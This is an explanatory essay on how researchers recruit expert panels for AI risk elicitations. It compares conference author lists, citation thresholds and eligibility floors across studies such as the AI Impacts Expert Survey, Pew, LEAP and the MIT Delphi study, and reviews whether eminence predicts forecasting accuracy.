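# Recruiting Expert Panelists for AI Risk Elicitations

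## What does recruiting an expert panel on AI risk involve?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, often as probabilities, on questions that there is too little data to answer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) traces it to mid-twentieth-century systems theory and decision analysis, and lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency among its later users. AI risk researchers use it to ask how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, and how soon. Such harm can range from a costly cyberattack to human extinction.

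There is very little data on these questions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the catastrophes at issue have not happened, and that tests of AI systems can show that a capability exists but reveal little about how likely it is to be used or how much harm would follow. Elicitation fills part of that gap for now, but M. Granger Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

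Recruiting a panel involves deciding whom to ask, and that choice can change the results substantially. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked three groups how likely it is that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 70%, and members of the general public said 35%.

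### Four kinds of study

In a mass survey, researchers send one questionnaire to thousands of people and report the distribution of answers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest published example, the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. A standing forecasting panel is a fixed group that answers new questions over time. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose ninth wave ran in May and June 2026. In a Delphi study, panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the other panelists' ratings and reasons. The MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 experts for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. In a small in-depth panel, a handful of people make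 many detailed estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a panel of nine cybersecurity experts.

Much of the difference in size is due to how much the organisers ask of each person, because thousands of people will not do long, demanding work for a researcher they have never met. The Expert Survey takes about 15 minutes. In contrast, the organisers asked the nine cybersecurity experts for 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks. Each estimate required a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, a statement of confidence in that range, and a written rationale.

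### From a population to a published number

Recruitment follows the same steps in all four kinds of study, and people drop out or join at each step. An invented example with round numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a team wants to know what the 1,000 people who work on AI risk in some country think. Those 1,000 people are the target population, the group whose judgment the study is meant to represent. The team has no list of them, so it uses the author list of a large conference, which has 700 names, as its sampling frame. Only 600 of the 700 belong to the target population (the other 100 wrote one paper and moved on to other work), so 400 people in that population are already missing before the team sends any invitations.

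The team finds working addresses for 500 of the 700 authors and invites them all. It also invites 50 people who were not on the author list but whom some of those authors suggested, for a total of 550. Of these, 110 answer, a response rate of 20%. Ten of the 110 fail the screening questions or give up halfway, so the published result is based on 100 panelists. A reader who sees only "100 experts, 20% response rate" cannot know about the 400.

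A panel can come to differ from its target population in two main places along this path. The first is between the population and the frame, where leaving out part of the population causes coverage error. If the 600 people on the list would put the chance of some disaster at 10% on average, and the 400 missing people would put it at 20%, the true average for the population is 14%. The team will get about 10% even if all 600 reply, and writing to more people from the same list will not help.

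The other place is the gap between the invitation list and the people who answer. Nonresponse occurs when invited people don't answer, whether they refuse or stay silent. If the 440 silent people in the example think like the 110 who replied, nonresponse only makes the result less precise. If worried people are more likely to reply, the result overstates how worried the invited people are. This is nonresponse bias, and its size depends on how many people don't answer and how far their views differ from those of the people who do.

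The standard example of both errors is a poll for the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The returns pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Bit by Bit's *Representation* explains that the coverage problem arose because people with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and leaned towards Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. The large number of replies fixed neither problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic bias.

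Survey researchers treat undercoverage and nonresponse as distinct errors, but *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* notes that they are often connected in practice. This could happen with experts too. Knol and colleagues describe an elicitation on genetically modified crops whose organisers wanted people from regulatory authorities on the panel. The regulators were hard to recruit because they were too busy and were uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment. An organiser can reduce undercoverage by adding such people to the frame, but they may then not respond.

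### Describing a field, or getting the best judgment

So far the example has assumed that the panel ought to resemble a population. For some studies that is the wrong standard.

The organiser of an expert panel picks particular people for what they know. Chance plays no part, and no margin of error connects their answers to any wider group. In a probability sample, by contrast, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and everyone selected answers. Mathematics can then guarantee how well the sample represents the population, although Bit by Bit's *Who to ask* notes that real surveys rarely meet these conditions. Knol and colleagues report a rule of thumb among practitioners that a panel needs at least six experts and gains little beyond twelve. Twelve people are far too few for an opinion poll, so the rule makes sense only if panelists are there to contribute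 evidence and arguments, most of which a dozen well-chosen people can supply. Where stakes are high or values differ, Knol and colleagues also want opposing views fairly represented, which the organiser of a small panel has to arrange deliberately.

These two designs serve two aims. One is to describe what a field believes. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey, defends its work largely on this ground. It argues in its *FAQ* that researchers' guesses are worth collecting, even if they are probably not reliable forecasts, because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.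 If the sample is sound, this finding about AI researchers holds whatever AI goes on to do.

The other aim is to get the best available judgment, for example to supply a number for a risk model. For this purpose, an accurate report of what people believe is no use if the belief is badly wrong.

The two aims call for different lists of people to invite. A study that describes AI researchers has to include people who publish on image compression at the best conferences and have never thought about catastrophe, because without them it would describe some other group. A study seeking the best judgment has little reason to invite them. There are many such researchers. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal", when asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

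People who have made a special study of AI risk may have done so because it already worried them, so using that 10.3% as the list for the second aim could select for opinion as well as knowledge. Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists over forecasters for their own panel because telling 24 kinds of AI risk apart takes technical knowledge. They acknowledge a related drawback, which is that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated (may match real frequencies less closely). *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also favors people who know the subject over people trained in probability and statistics.

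Reputation is not much of a guide to judgement either. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that highly regarded experts are routinely no better than novices at making judgements. Some researchers hedge by recruiting both specialists and superforecasters. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for a pilot study on how far AI might speed up its own development.

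The second aim also assumes that somebody has the relevant knowledge, which the first does not. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some experts can make informed predictions from topics on which nobody can. Knol and colleagues write that experts "cannot make up knowledge that does not exist yet". If nobody can make an informed prediction about a question, a survey can still record what experts believe about it, but a search for the best judgment may find nothing useful.

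### Why AI risk is a hard case

Surgeons can be found through a licensing register, but experts on AI risk have no register or licence, so each research team writes its own definition. The Expert Survey defines an expert as someone who has published at a leading AI venue. Saeri and colleagues wanted people with knowledge, experience or research contributions related to harms from AI, which includes policy advisers who have never trained a model. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the state of AI in 2035. The headline of Brandt and Segal's article on the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls them only "experts", but the text gives their field. A researcher who works on image compression would qualify for the first study and probably neither of the others. Because the three studies define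 experts differently, their results are not competing measurements of the same thing.

The relevant knowledge is also spread across several professions. How likely it is that AI will help someone cause an epidemic depends on what the models can do, how hard the laboratory work is, who would want to try, and how health authorities would respond. Few people know more than one or two of these things well. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates require people with both deep knowledge of a risk and enough background in AI, and that such people are very rare. Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding of AI to become more common with time. The shortage affects large panels too. In Saeri and colleagues' study of 272 experts, panelists could rate severity only for risks they knew about, and the number of raters per risk ranged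 from 34 to 163.

Answers about AI risk are also hard to check, whereas engineers can test a model of flood risk against flood records. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for decades, so a recruiter cannot pick people who have been right about such things before.

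Shorter-term questions help a little. The same panelists gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and that forecast can be checked by then. Organisers can also include test questions whose answers they know and the panelists do not, as a Dutch elicitation on food poisoning from chicken did. No one has been able to establish whether people who do well on either kind of question are also good judges of catastrophes late in the century.

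Recruiters have to rely on visible signs of knowledge, and they have five main ways to find people who show them. They can write to researchers whose papers appear in the proceedings of major AI conferences. They can set an eligibility threshold, such as a minimum number of papers or citations, and invite those who meet it. They can use peer nomination, asking people in the field to name its experts and inviting those who are named, or named most often. They can use snowball referral, in which each invited person may suggest others, who may do the same. Or they can send invitations through professional networks and publish an open call for volunteers.

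## Whom do conference author lists reach, and whom do they miss?

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the proceedings name every author, so a survey team can collect thousands of names without asking anyone for recommendations. But the lists include only people who write papers, and only those who published at the venues the team picked. There is no ready-made list of AI experts to use instead, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* both point out.

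### From proceedings to invitations

The first step is to choose venues and years. For the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Sandkühler and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Three were NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which AI Impacts regards as the top machine learning conferences. The others were AAAI and IJCAI, conferences of slightly lower standing that cover a wider range of AI topics, and JMLR, a machine learning journal. Invitations went out in October 2023, so the list missed anyone whose first paper came out that year. It also missed veterans who had published nothing at these venues in 2022.

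Next, the team extracts the authors' names and merges duplicates. People who opened the 2023 survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues, so nearly a quarter of the entries on an unmerged list would have been repeats. After this step, Sandkühler and colleagues had about 21,800 names.

The team then looked for email addresses in the papers themselves, other AI papers and elsewhere. They found 20,066, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459. About 15% of the people on the list therefore had no chance to decide whether to take part. People who have changed jobs are probably overrepresented in this group, because a paper gives the address an author had when it appeared.

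Finally, the team invites either everyone on the list or a random sample. In 2022, Sandkühler and colleagues invited a random half of the authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. They got 738 respondents, 17% of those they contacted. In 2023, they invited everyone on their list and got 2,778 respondents, or 15%. Inviting a random half makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them, whereas the choice of venues can.

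### Did four more venues change the answers?

The survey's expansion from two venues to six made its results harder to interpret. The survey asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers might have changed their minds, or those from the four new venues might have expected faster progress all along.

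Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in their January 2024 preprint that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion, and the October 2025 journal version gives the figures. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had not. The comparison covers 38 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and the two groups' 50% dates were less than 0.6 years apart for 35 of them. For high-level machine intelligence the gap was about three months, so the new venues cannot explain a 13-year shift.

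The largest gap, 6.3 years, was for the automation of every human occupation. The forecast for that milestone moved by 48 years between the two rounds, so most of that change must also have come from something other than the new venues.

So the comparison serves its purpose, but it has some weaknesses as a general test of whether venues matter. The table gives no margins of error, and the NeurIPS and ICML group includes 529 people who had also published at one of the new venues, which would obscure any difference. Sandkühler and colleagues add that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample, but this is a weaker test, because those authors make up 58% of it. A ten-point gap between the old and new groups would appear as only about four points in this second comparison.

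A more serious limitation is that all 38 milestones concern timing, so the table doesn't compare the groups' answers to any question about risk. AI Impacts notes that answers on existential risk were similar before and after the expansion. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both rounds, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The new venues may have contributed to these declines, but so may the events of the intervening year, which included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. Comparing the two rounds cannot separate the effect of the venues from the effect of those events.

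AI Impacts ran a fourth, very similar round in 2024, for which it contacted tens of thousands of people.

### Wider lists

Pew Research Center surveyed American experts in 2024 to compare them with the American public. It wanted a broader range of people than the top technical conferences supply, so it chose 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024, with advice from three outside specialists. The list included NeurIPS and AAAI, as well as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society (AIES), which cover the ethics and social effects of AI. It also included trade events, such as the AI Summit New York and the AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit, and meetings on AI in government, finance and health care.

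Many of these events don't publish proceedings, so Pew took names from their speaker lists. It then removed people who lived outside the United States, checking LinkedIn profiles and personal websites when an affiliation left their location unclear. This produced 8,377 names and 7,933 email addresses. Of those invited, 1,013 people responded, or about 13%.

Speaker lists include people who work with AI but never write papers, whom author lists miss. They also have their own bias, because the organisers of a trade event pick its speakers and may well prefer people with a product to promote, whereas reviewers decide which papers get into NeurIPS. Pew's list leaves out ICML and ICLR, so it isn't simply a larger version of the Expert Survey's.

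Pew also tried to reach groups that are scarce in computing jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy says the list included affinity groups that meet at NeurIPS, such as Women in ML and Black in AI, for this reason. This mattered because male and female experts differed in some of their views. Kennedy adds that Pew left the responses unweighted because nobody knows the makeup of the AI expert population, and that they represent only the people who answered.

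O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sampled even more widely, drawing on arXiv, a server where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, instead of on particular venues. They took papers dated January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The 43,325 papers had 165,226 distinct authors, and the team invited a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. It analysed 4,260 responses and first published the results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

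O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, and 23% of their respondents worked in industry or government. The list also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. A list this broad also reaches some people with only a loose connection to AI, and about one respondent in twenty said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

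The two survey teams disagree about whose method is better. AI Impacts gives the response rate of the London survey as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed (4.3% of those invited). AI Impacts also objects that the London team selected its own survey population and was not transparent about it. The first objection applies equally to AI Impacts, which selected its six venues, and the 2026 paper answers much of the second by stating the categories and dates used.

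The two headline results are compatible. Only 3% of the London respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI worried them most, and the median respondent to the 2023 Expert Survey gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance. A person can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, so we can't infer anything about the two lists from the difference between these results.

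*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 35% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Three more years of AI progress could explain the difference, but so could differences in the wording of the question or the list used to recruit respondents.

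### Four lists from 2012–13

Sending one questionnaire to several lists at about the same time helps show whether the list matters. Müller and Bostrom did this for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), sending the same short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Earlier polls had mostly questioned the people at a single meeting, such as 21 participants in a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be an existential catastrophe.

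| List | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
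| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The groups' dates were close, especially given how uncertain everyone was, but their probabilities of catastrophe were not. The philosophy conference group and the most cited authors gave dates two years apart, yet the conference group's probability of catastrophe was more than twice as high. Müller and Bostrom remark on the gap between the two conference groups, which they call theoretical, and the two technical groups. Chance and nonresponse could account for part of this gap, because the technical groups are small and 90% of the Greek members never replied. Still, the two technical groups gave similar answers even though their lists came from quite different sources.

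The pooled figure for existential catastrophe was 18%. It owes a lot to the participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. If each list had counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the figure would have been about 12%. (The total of 170 also counts some people more than once, because Müller and Bostrom entered a person's answers under every list that person belonged to.)

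Participants also knew who was writing to them, because Müller had organised the philosophy conference and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the other two. Müller and Bostrom connect this familiarity with the high response rates. In effect, the people who answered most readily had already travelled to hear about questions that interested the organisers.

### What an open rule offers

The later surveys avoid this by taking names from venues that the survey team doesn't run. The main argument for author lists is that once a team has announced its venues and years, it cannot quietly add friends or leave out critics, and an outsider can check whether a given person belongs on the list. AI Impacts contrasts its approach with surveys that rely on less transparent judgments of expertise or that spread from person to person.

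The rule can also be reused every year, since the same venues yield a new list. This allowed Sandkühler and colleagues to check whether the additional venues had caused the 13-year shift. The team also has the name of everyone it invited, so it can look up the people who did not reply and compare them with those who did.

An open rule can still be a poor measure of expertise. A paper with ten authors adds ten people to the list, and a student who ran some of the experiments counts as much as a professor with thirty years in the subject. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. A survey can instead invite only the corresponding author, the person named as the contact for each paper. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao, Calice and Brossard did this in a survey of AI scientists drawn from the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications.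 Doing so shortens the list, but the corresponding author may also be a student.

Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on views about extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their field, 51% of those with at least ten, and 48% of those with at least twenty. The decline is fairly steady, although the table doesn't give the size of each group and the most senior one may be small. A survey restricted to experienced researchers would probably have reported somewhat less concern, but broadly similar results.

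People who don't publish never receive the questionnaire, so their absence is harder to measure. The Expert Survey's list leaves out company researchers whose employers keep results secret and officials who have spent years on AI policy, however much they know. More than 75% of the London respondents worked in universities, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to collect as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, come to dominate the field. This is a gap in coverage for a survey of what AI researchers in general believe, but it matters more if the aim is to get the best judgment about catastrophes, since some of the most relevant evidence may be inside those companies.

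### The missing ethics conferences

Choosing venues also means deciding what counts as AI research. For the 2023 Expert Survey, AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six, partly to meet earlier complaints that the survey didn't represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list still left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the "top AI venues" for AI and ethics. People who publish there study the harm that AI systems do, so their absence from a survey about the effects of AI is odd.

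AI Impacts cannot rebut Mitchell's criticism by pointing out that adding four venues to its original two made almost no difference. All six venues were technical. We would expect authors at ICLR to think like authors at NeurIPS, so we can infer little from their agreement about authors at a conference on fairness and accountability. The comparison also covered only timing, and Müller and Bostrom's lists show that groups can roughly agree about timing while differing widely about catastrophe.

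We can estimate how much omitting FAccT and AIES could have changed the headline result. Suppose that including them would have added 1,000 new names (an invented figure) to the list of 21,800, that these people would have responded at the same rate as everyone else, and that every respondent among them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The share of respondents who gave at least 5% would then have fallen from 58% to 55%, and the median would still have been 5%. Under the same assumptions about response rates and answers, bringing the median below 5% would take about 3,400 extra authors. The omission is therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

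Adding the two conferences would not have satisfied someone who wants the views of ethics researchers to count, because by the same arithmetic those researchers would have made up about 4% of the sample and barely changed the average. That share is fair if the survey is meant to describe everyone who publishes on AI. If it is meant to find the best judgment about harm, there is no reason to weight a specialty by the number of papers it produces. Pew included these authors on its list, so surveying them is possible, although its first invitations brought in very few completed questionnaires. Asking them the same risk questions as the NeurIPS authors and reporting the two sets of answers separately would settle the dispute.

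## What do publication and citation thresholds select for?

Conference author lists count students and professors equally. An organiser who doesn't want that can use publication records to set either a ranking or a floor. In a ranking, such as Müller and Bostrom's list of the 100 most cited AI authors, people are ordered, usually by citations, and the organiser invites from the top down. With a floor, anyone above a minimum is eligible, so a researcher with 50,000 citations has no advantage over one who barely qualifies.

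Citations measure how much other researchers have used somebody's work. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) compares them to "likes" on social media, and argues that the total is informative because many scientists contribute to it, mostly independently. But a paper can be useful because it introduces a dataset or software, and producing those doesn't require good judgment about the future.

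Citations are also spread very unevenly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a small Delphi study that invited 32 people with experience in economics or forecasting, 15 of whom responded. Ten of the 15 had published on the topic. They averaged 5,978 citations but had a median of 1,195, so the five most cited people held at least 90% of the group's citations. A minimum of 1,000 citations could have excluded up to five of the ten. The other five respondents had published nothing on the topic, so any minimum number of publications on it would have excluded them.

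### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel finds its experts

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ranked people by citations for some of their lists but did not use citations for others. They say they wanted the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They built a separate sampling frame for each of four groups and later extended all four to get enough respondents.

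| Group | Main sources | Initial frame | Extended frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most cited authors; first authors of top-rated conference papers | 454 | 719 |
| Economists | Most cited authors on AI, technology and growth; a standing panel of prominent economists | 391 | 773 |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 561 | 1,640 |
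| Policy | Research staff at think tanks | 367 | 881 |

For the computer scientists, the team started with OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. It took papers published since 2012 on a list of AI topics, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations, and selected the 200 authors with the most citations overall. This method favours people with long publishing careers. The team therefore estimated each remaining author's career length from the date of their first publication, and added the 100 with the most citations per year among those who had started within the past 12 years. Among the people on the combined list of 300 for whom the team could find a citation count, the median was about 138,000.

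Even 100 places for newer researchers will mostly go to people whose papers have had time to collect citations. To find younger researchers, the team used review scores from papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. Reviewers rate each paper and state how confident they are. The team multiplied each rating by its confidence score, added up the results for each paper, and divided the sum by the number of reviews raised to the power 0.9. This is close to a plain average but slightly favours papers with more reviews. If all the reviews are identical, a paper with four scores about 3% higher than a paper with three. The team then took first authors from the top 40 papers at the latest edition of each conference, the top 20 at the edition before, and the top 10 at each earlier edition back to 2021.

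The economists came mainly from RePEc, a database of economics papers. One search covered papers on technological change that mention AI, and the team took the top 300 authors by citations per year. A broader search on technology and growth supplied another 57 (the team had meant to take 50 but made a clerical error). The team then kept only people with at least 400 citations or a position at one of the top 50 institutions, which left 323. It also invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, who work in every field of economics and need not have written about AI.

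To recruit industry staff, the team ranked employers. It selected 20 companies that had either used the most computing power to train a model or built the models that did best on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It invited named contributors to these companies' recent models, with more places for the companies at the top. It also chose engineers and researchers at random from the 30 AI-related companies that had raised the most money, each at least $500 million. A company's fundraising reflects what investors think of it, but is weak evidence of the expertise of a randomly chosen engineer who works there.

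The policy list came from 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them. The team picked five researchers at random from each, or fewer where it could not find five, so a small organisation counted as much as a large one.

Finally, the team took the 173 people on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, sorted them into the four groups, and left out those who didn't fit. This can reach influential people with few or no citations, but it leaves the choice to a magazine. People recommended by other invitees had to fit one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers).

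LEAP's purpose is to learn what prominent people think, so selecting for prominence makes sense. A minister can use such a panel's forecasts to learn what her likely advisers believe. The forecasts are less useful as a description of what AI researchers in general believe, and whether prominent people are also better forecasters is a separate question.

### Citations per year

Five members of the LEAP team also worked on Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which compares economists' forecasts with those of AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It combined a ranking with a minimum threshold. To build part of the list of economists who work on AI, the researchers divided each paper's citations by its age and summed the results for each author.

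Suppose Ana's only paper is ten years old and has 200 citations, and Ben's only paper is two years old and has 60. Ana's paper scores 20 a year and Ben's scores 30, so Ben ranks higher. If Ana also has a five-year-old paper with 75 citations, she gains 15 points and overtakes him with 35. So the measure corrects for the age of papers but still favours people who have written many. It can also be erratic for very new papers. A month-old paper with five citations would score 60 a year. The LEAP team, which used the same kind of measure, therefore counted every paper as at least six months old, which lowers that paper's score to 10.

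Economists who work on AI needed at least 300 total citations or a position at one of the top 100 economics institutions. Ana has 275 citations and Ben has 60, so neither qualifies on citations, despite Ben's recent success. Either could still qualify through a top-100 employer, as could a colleague with no citations. In practice, the rule is hardest to meet for newer researchers at less prestigious universities.

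Economists in this group also needed a PhD, a job as an economist with an organisation based in an OECD country, and at least one publication on the economics of AI. Publications that only used machine learning as a statistical tool didn't count. A separate group of well-known economists needed at least 1,000 citations or, again, a top-100 position. They also needed some mark of fame or influence, such as a Nobel Prize, a senior government post or a place among the top 1,000 authors in RePEc, but they did not need to have written about AI.

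Applying such detailed rules accurately requires good information about each person, and checking thousands of people is a lot of work. Karger and colleagues gave much of this work to an AI system with web search. The first version had technical limitations and may have let through people who didn't qualify, so the team repeated the screening with a better version after the survey closed.

### A floor that doesn't require citations

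Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for the MIT Delphi study. Panelists needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at universities, AI research labs, safety organisations, government agencies and think tanks. Policy documents and widely circulated preprints counted as contributions alongside peer-reviewed papers.

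Neither test requires a degree or any citations. A self-taught researcher can pass after two years at a safety organisation, and someone with no employer can pass with three well-known preprints. The panel included people from outside the usual institutions. Most of the study's 188 named authors were panelists, and more than 30 of the 188 list themselves as independent.

Of the 272 panelists, 269 had the two years of experience and 231 had the three contributions, so 41 people qualified through experience alone and three through contributions alone. Requiring contributions from everybody would have removed 15% of the panel, whereas dropping the contributions test would have removed only those three people. The screening relied on self-reported answers at the start of the survey, so someone could easily have exaggerated.

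*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set an even lower threshold, accepting anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. The survey went to only 1,090 of the many people who meet that standard, so the panel's makeup depended almost entirely on who was emailed. Most recipients were NeurIPS authors, and most of the AI safety researchers who took part came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

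### Three hard cases

Consider first an engineer who trains frontier models and stopped publishing when she joined her company. LEAP could find citation counts for only 59% of its industry panelists, compared with 95% of its computer scientists and 96% of its economists. Where counts were available, the industry panelists had a median of 9,100, which is higher than the computer scientists' 7,100. A citation floor would therefore keep the part of the industry group that most resembles academia and lose many of the others. (Some of the missing 41% may have publications that the team couldn't match to them.)

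LEAP can find this engineer through its lists of model contributors if her company publishes the names. The funding-based list had larger gaps. The team wanted 550 people and found 370, in part because its database had no contact details for ten of the 30 companies. She would qualify under the MIT rule after two years in a relevant role. Yet only nine of the MIT panelists who gave an employer, about 4%, worked at frontier AI companies, so making such people eligible isn't enough to get them to participate.

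The second case is a young specialist who has spent 18 months testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. She may know more about this than almost anyone, but she has two papers and 45 citations. She falls below both citation minimums in the economists study, and in LEAP's ranking of newer researchers she competes with people who have been publishing for up to 12 years. That ranking's topic list includes solar radiation forecasting and earthquake warning but not AI safety or alignment, so her papers count only if OpenAlex has filed them under a listed topic, such as adversarial robustness. Her best chance is a high score from conference reviewers, which she can get before anyone has had time to cite her.

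Inviting people by sub-area would find a specialist in a less widely read field more reliably. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security (separate from AI Impacts' survey), divided its subject into 105 sub-areas and invited the first author of each key paper in them. When the early responses left some categories short, its organisers contacted 45 more people. Under this method, a specialist competes only with others in her own sub-area, so she doesn't lose her place because image recognition has more readers. However, the organisers decide which sub-areas exist and which papers are key, so their own view of the field has more influence than it would with a citation count.

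The last case is a famous researcher whose citations come from unrelated work. Topic filters exclude the obvious examples, such as a physicist with 100,000 citations for work on particle collisions, who would not appear in LEAP's search of AI papers. But the same search would rank a pioneer of handwriting recognition very highly, though that work is no evidence of knowledge about cyberattacks or epidemics. In the economists study, someone could meet the 300-citation floor entirely through papers on trade policy and then qualify with one working paper on AI. The MIT contributions test handles this case better because it counts only work on AI governance and risk.

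All three cases involve the difference between how much work someone has done and whether it was on the right subject. Citation thresholds are good at measuring the amount of work. For a panel on AI risk, the subject seems more important, and a modest requirement for work on the right subject should select more relevant panelists than a high requirement for work on any subject.

### Do people with stronger records make better judgments?

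A citation threshold might be worth using despite its drawbacks if highly cited people gave more accurate answers. Most of the evidence comes from fields where researchers can check the answers, and it gives little support for ranking people by citations.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether citations predict forecasting accuracy. They asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task, then compared the forecasts with the results. Citations, academic rank, field and relevant experience were all unrelated to accuracy. The working paper compares 208 experts with PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and people recruited online. As a group, the experts did better than the non-experts, except at ranking the incentives. The experts' average forecast also beat 96% of their individual forecasts, which suggests that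 an organiser gains more by averaging many competent people than by searching for the most eminent.

Studies in other fields mostly agree. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, gave 123 life scientists factual questions from their own fields and concluded that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance. They mainly tested standing among colleagues, which rose with years of experience but had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy in any of six workshops. Each workshop had at most 25 people, so they could have missed a modest relationship. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, in which people judged whether published findings would hold up when repeated, also found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Accuracy did correlate moderately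 with numeracy and self-reported expertise in statistics.

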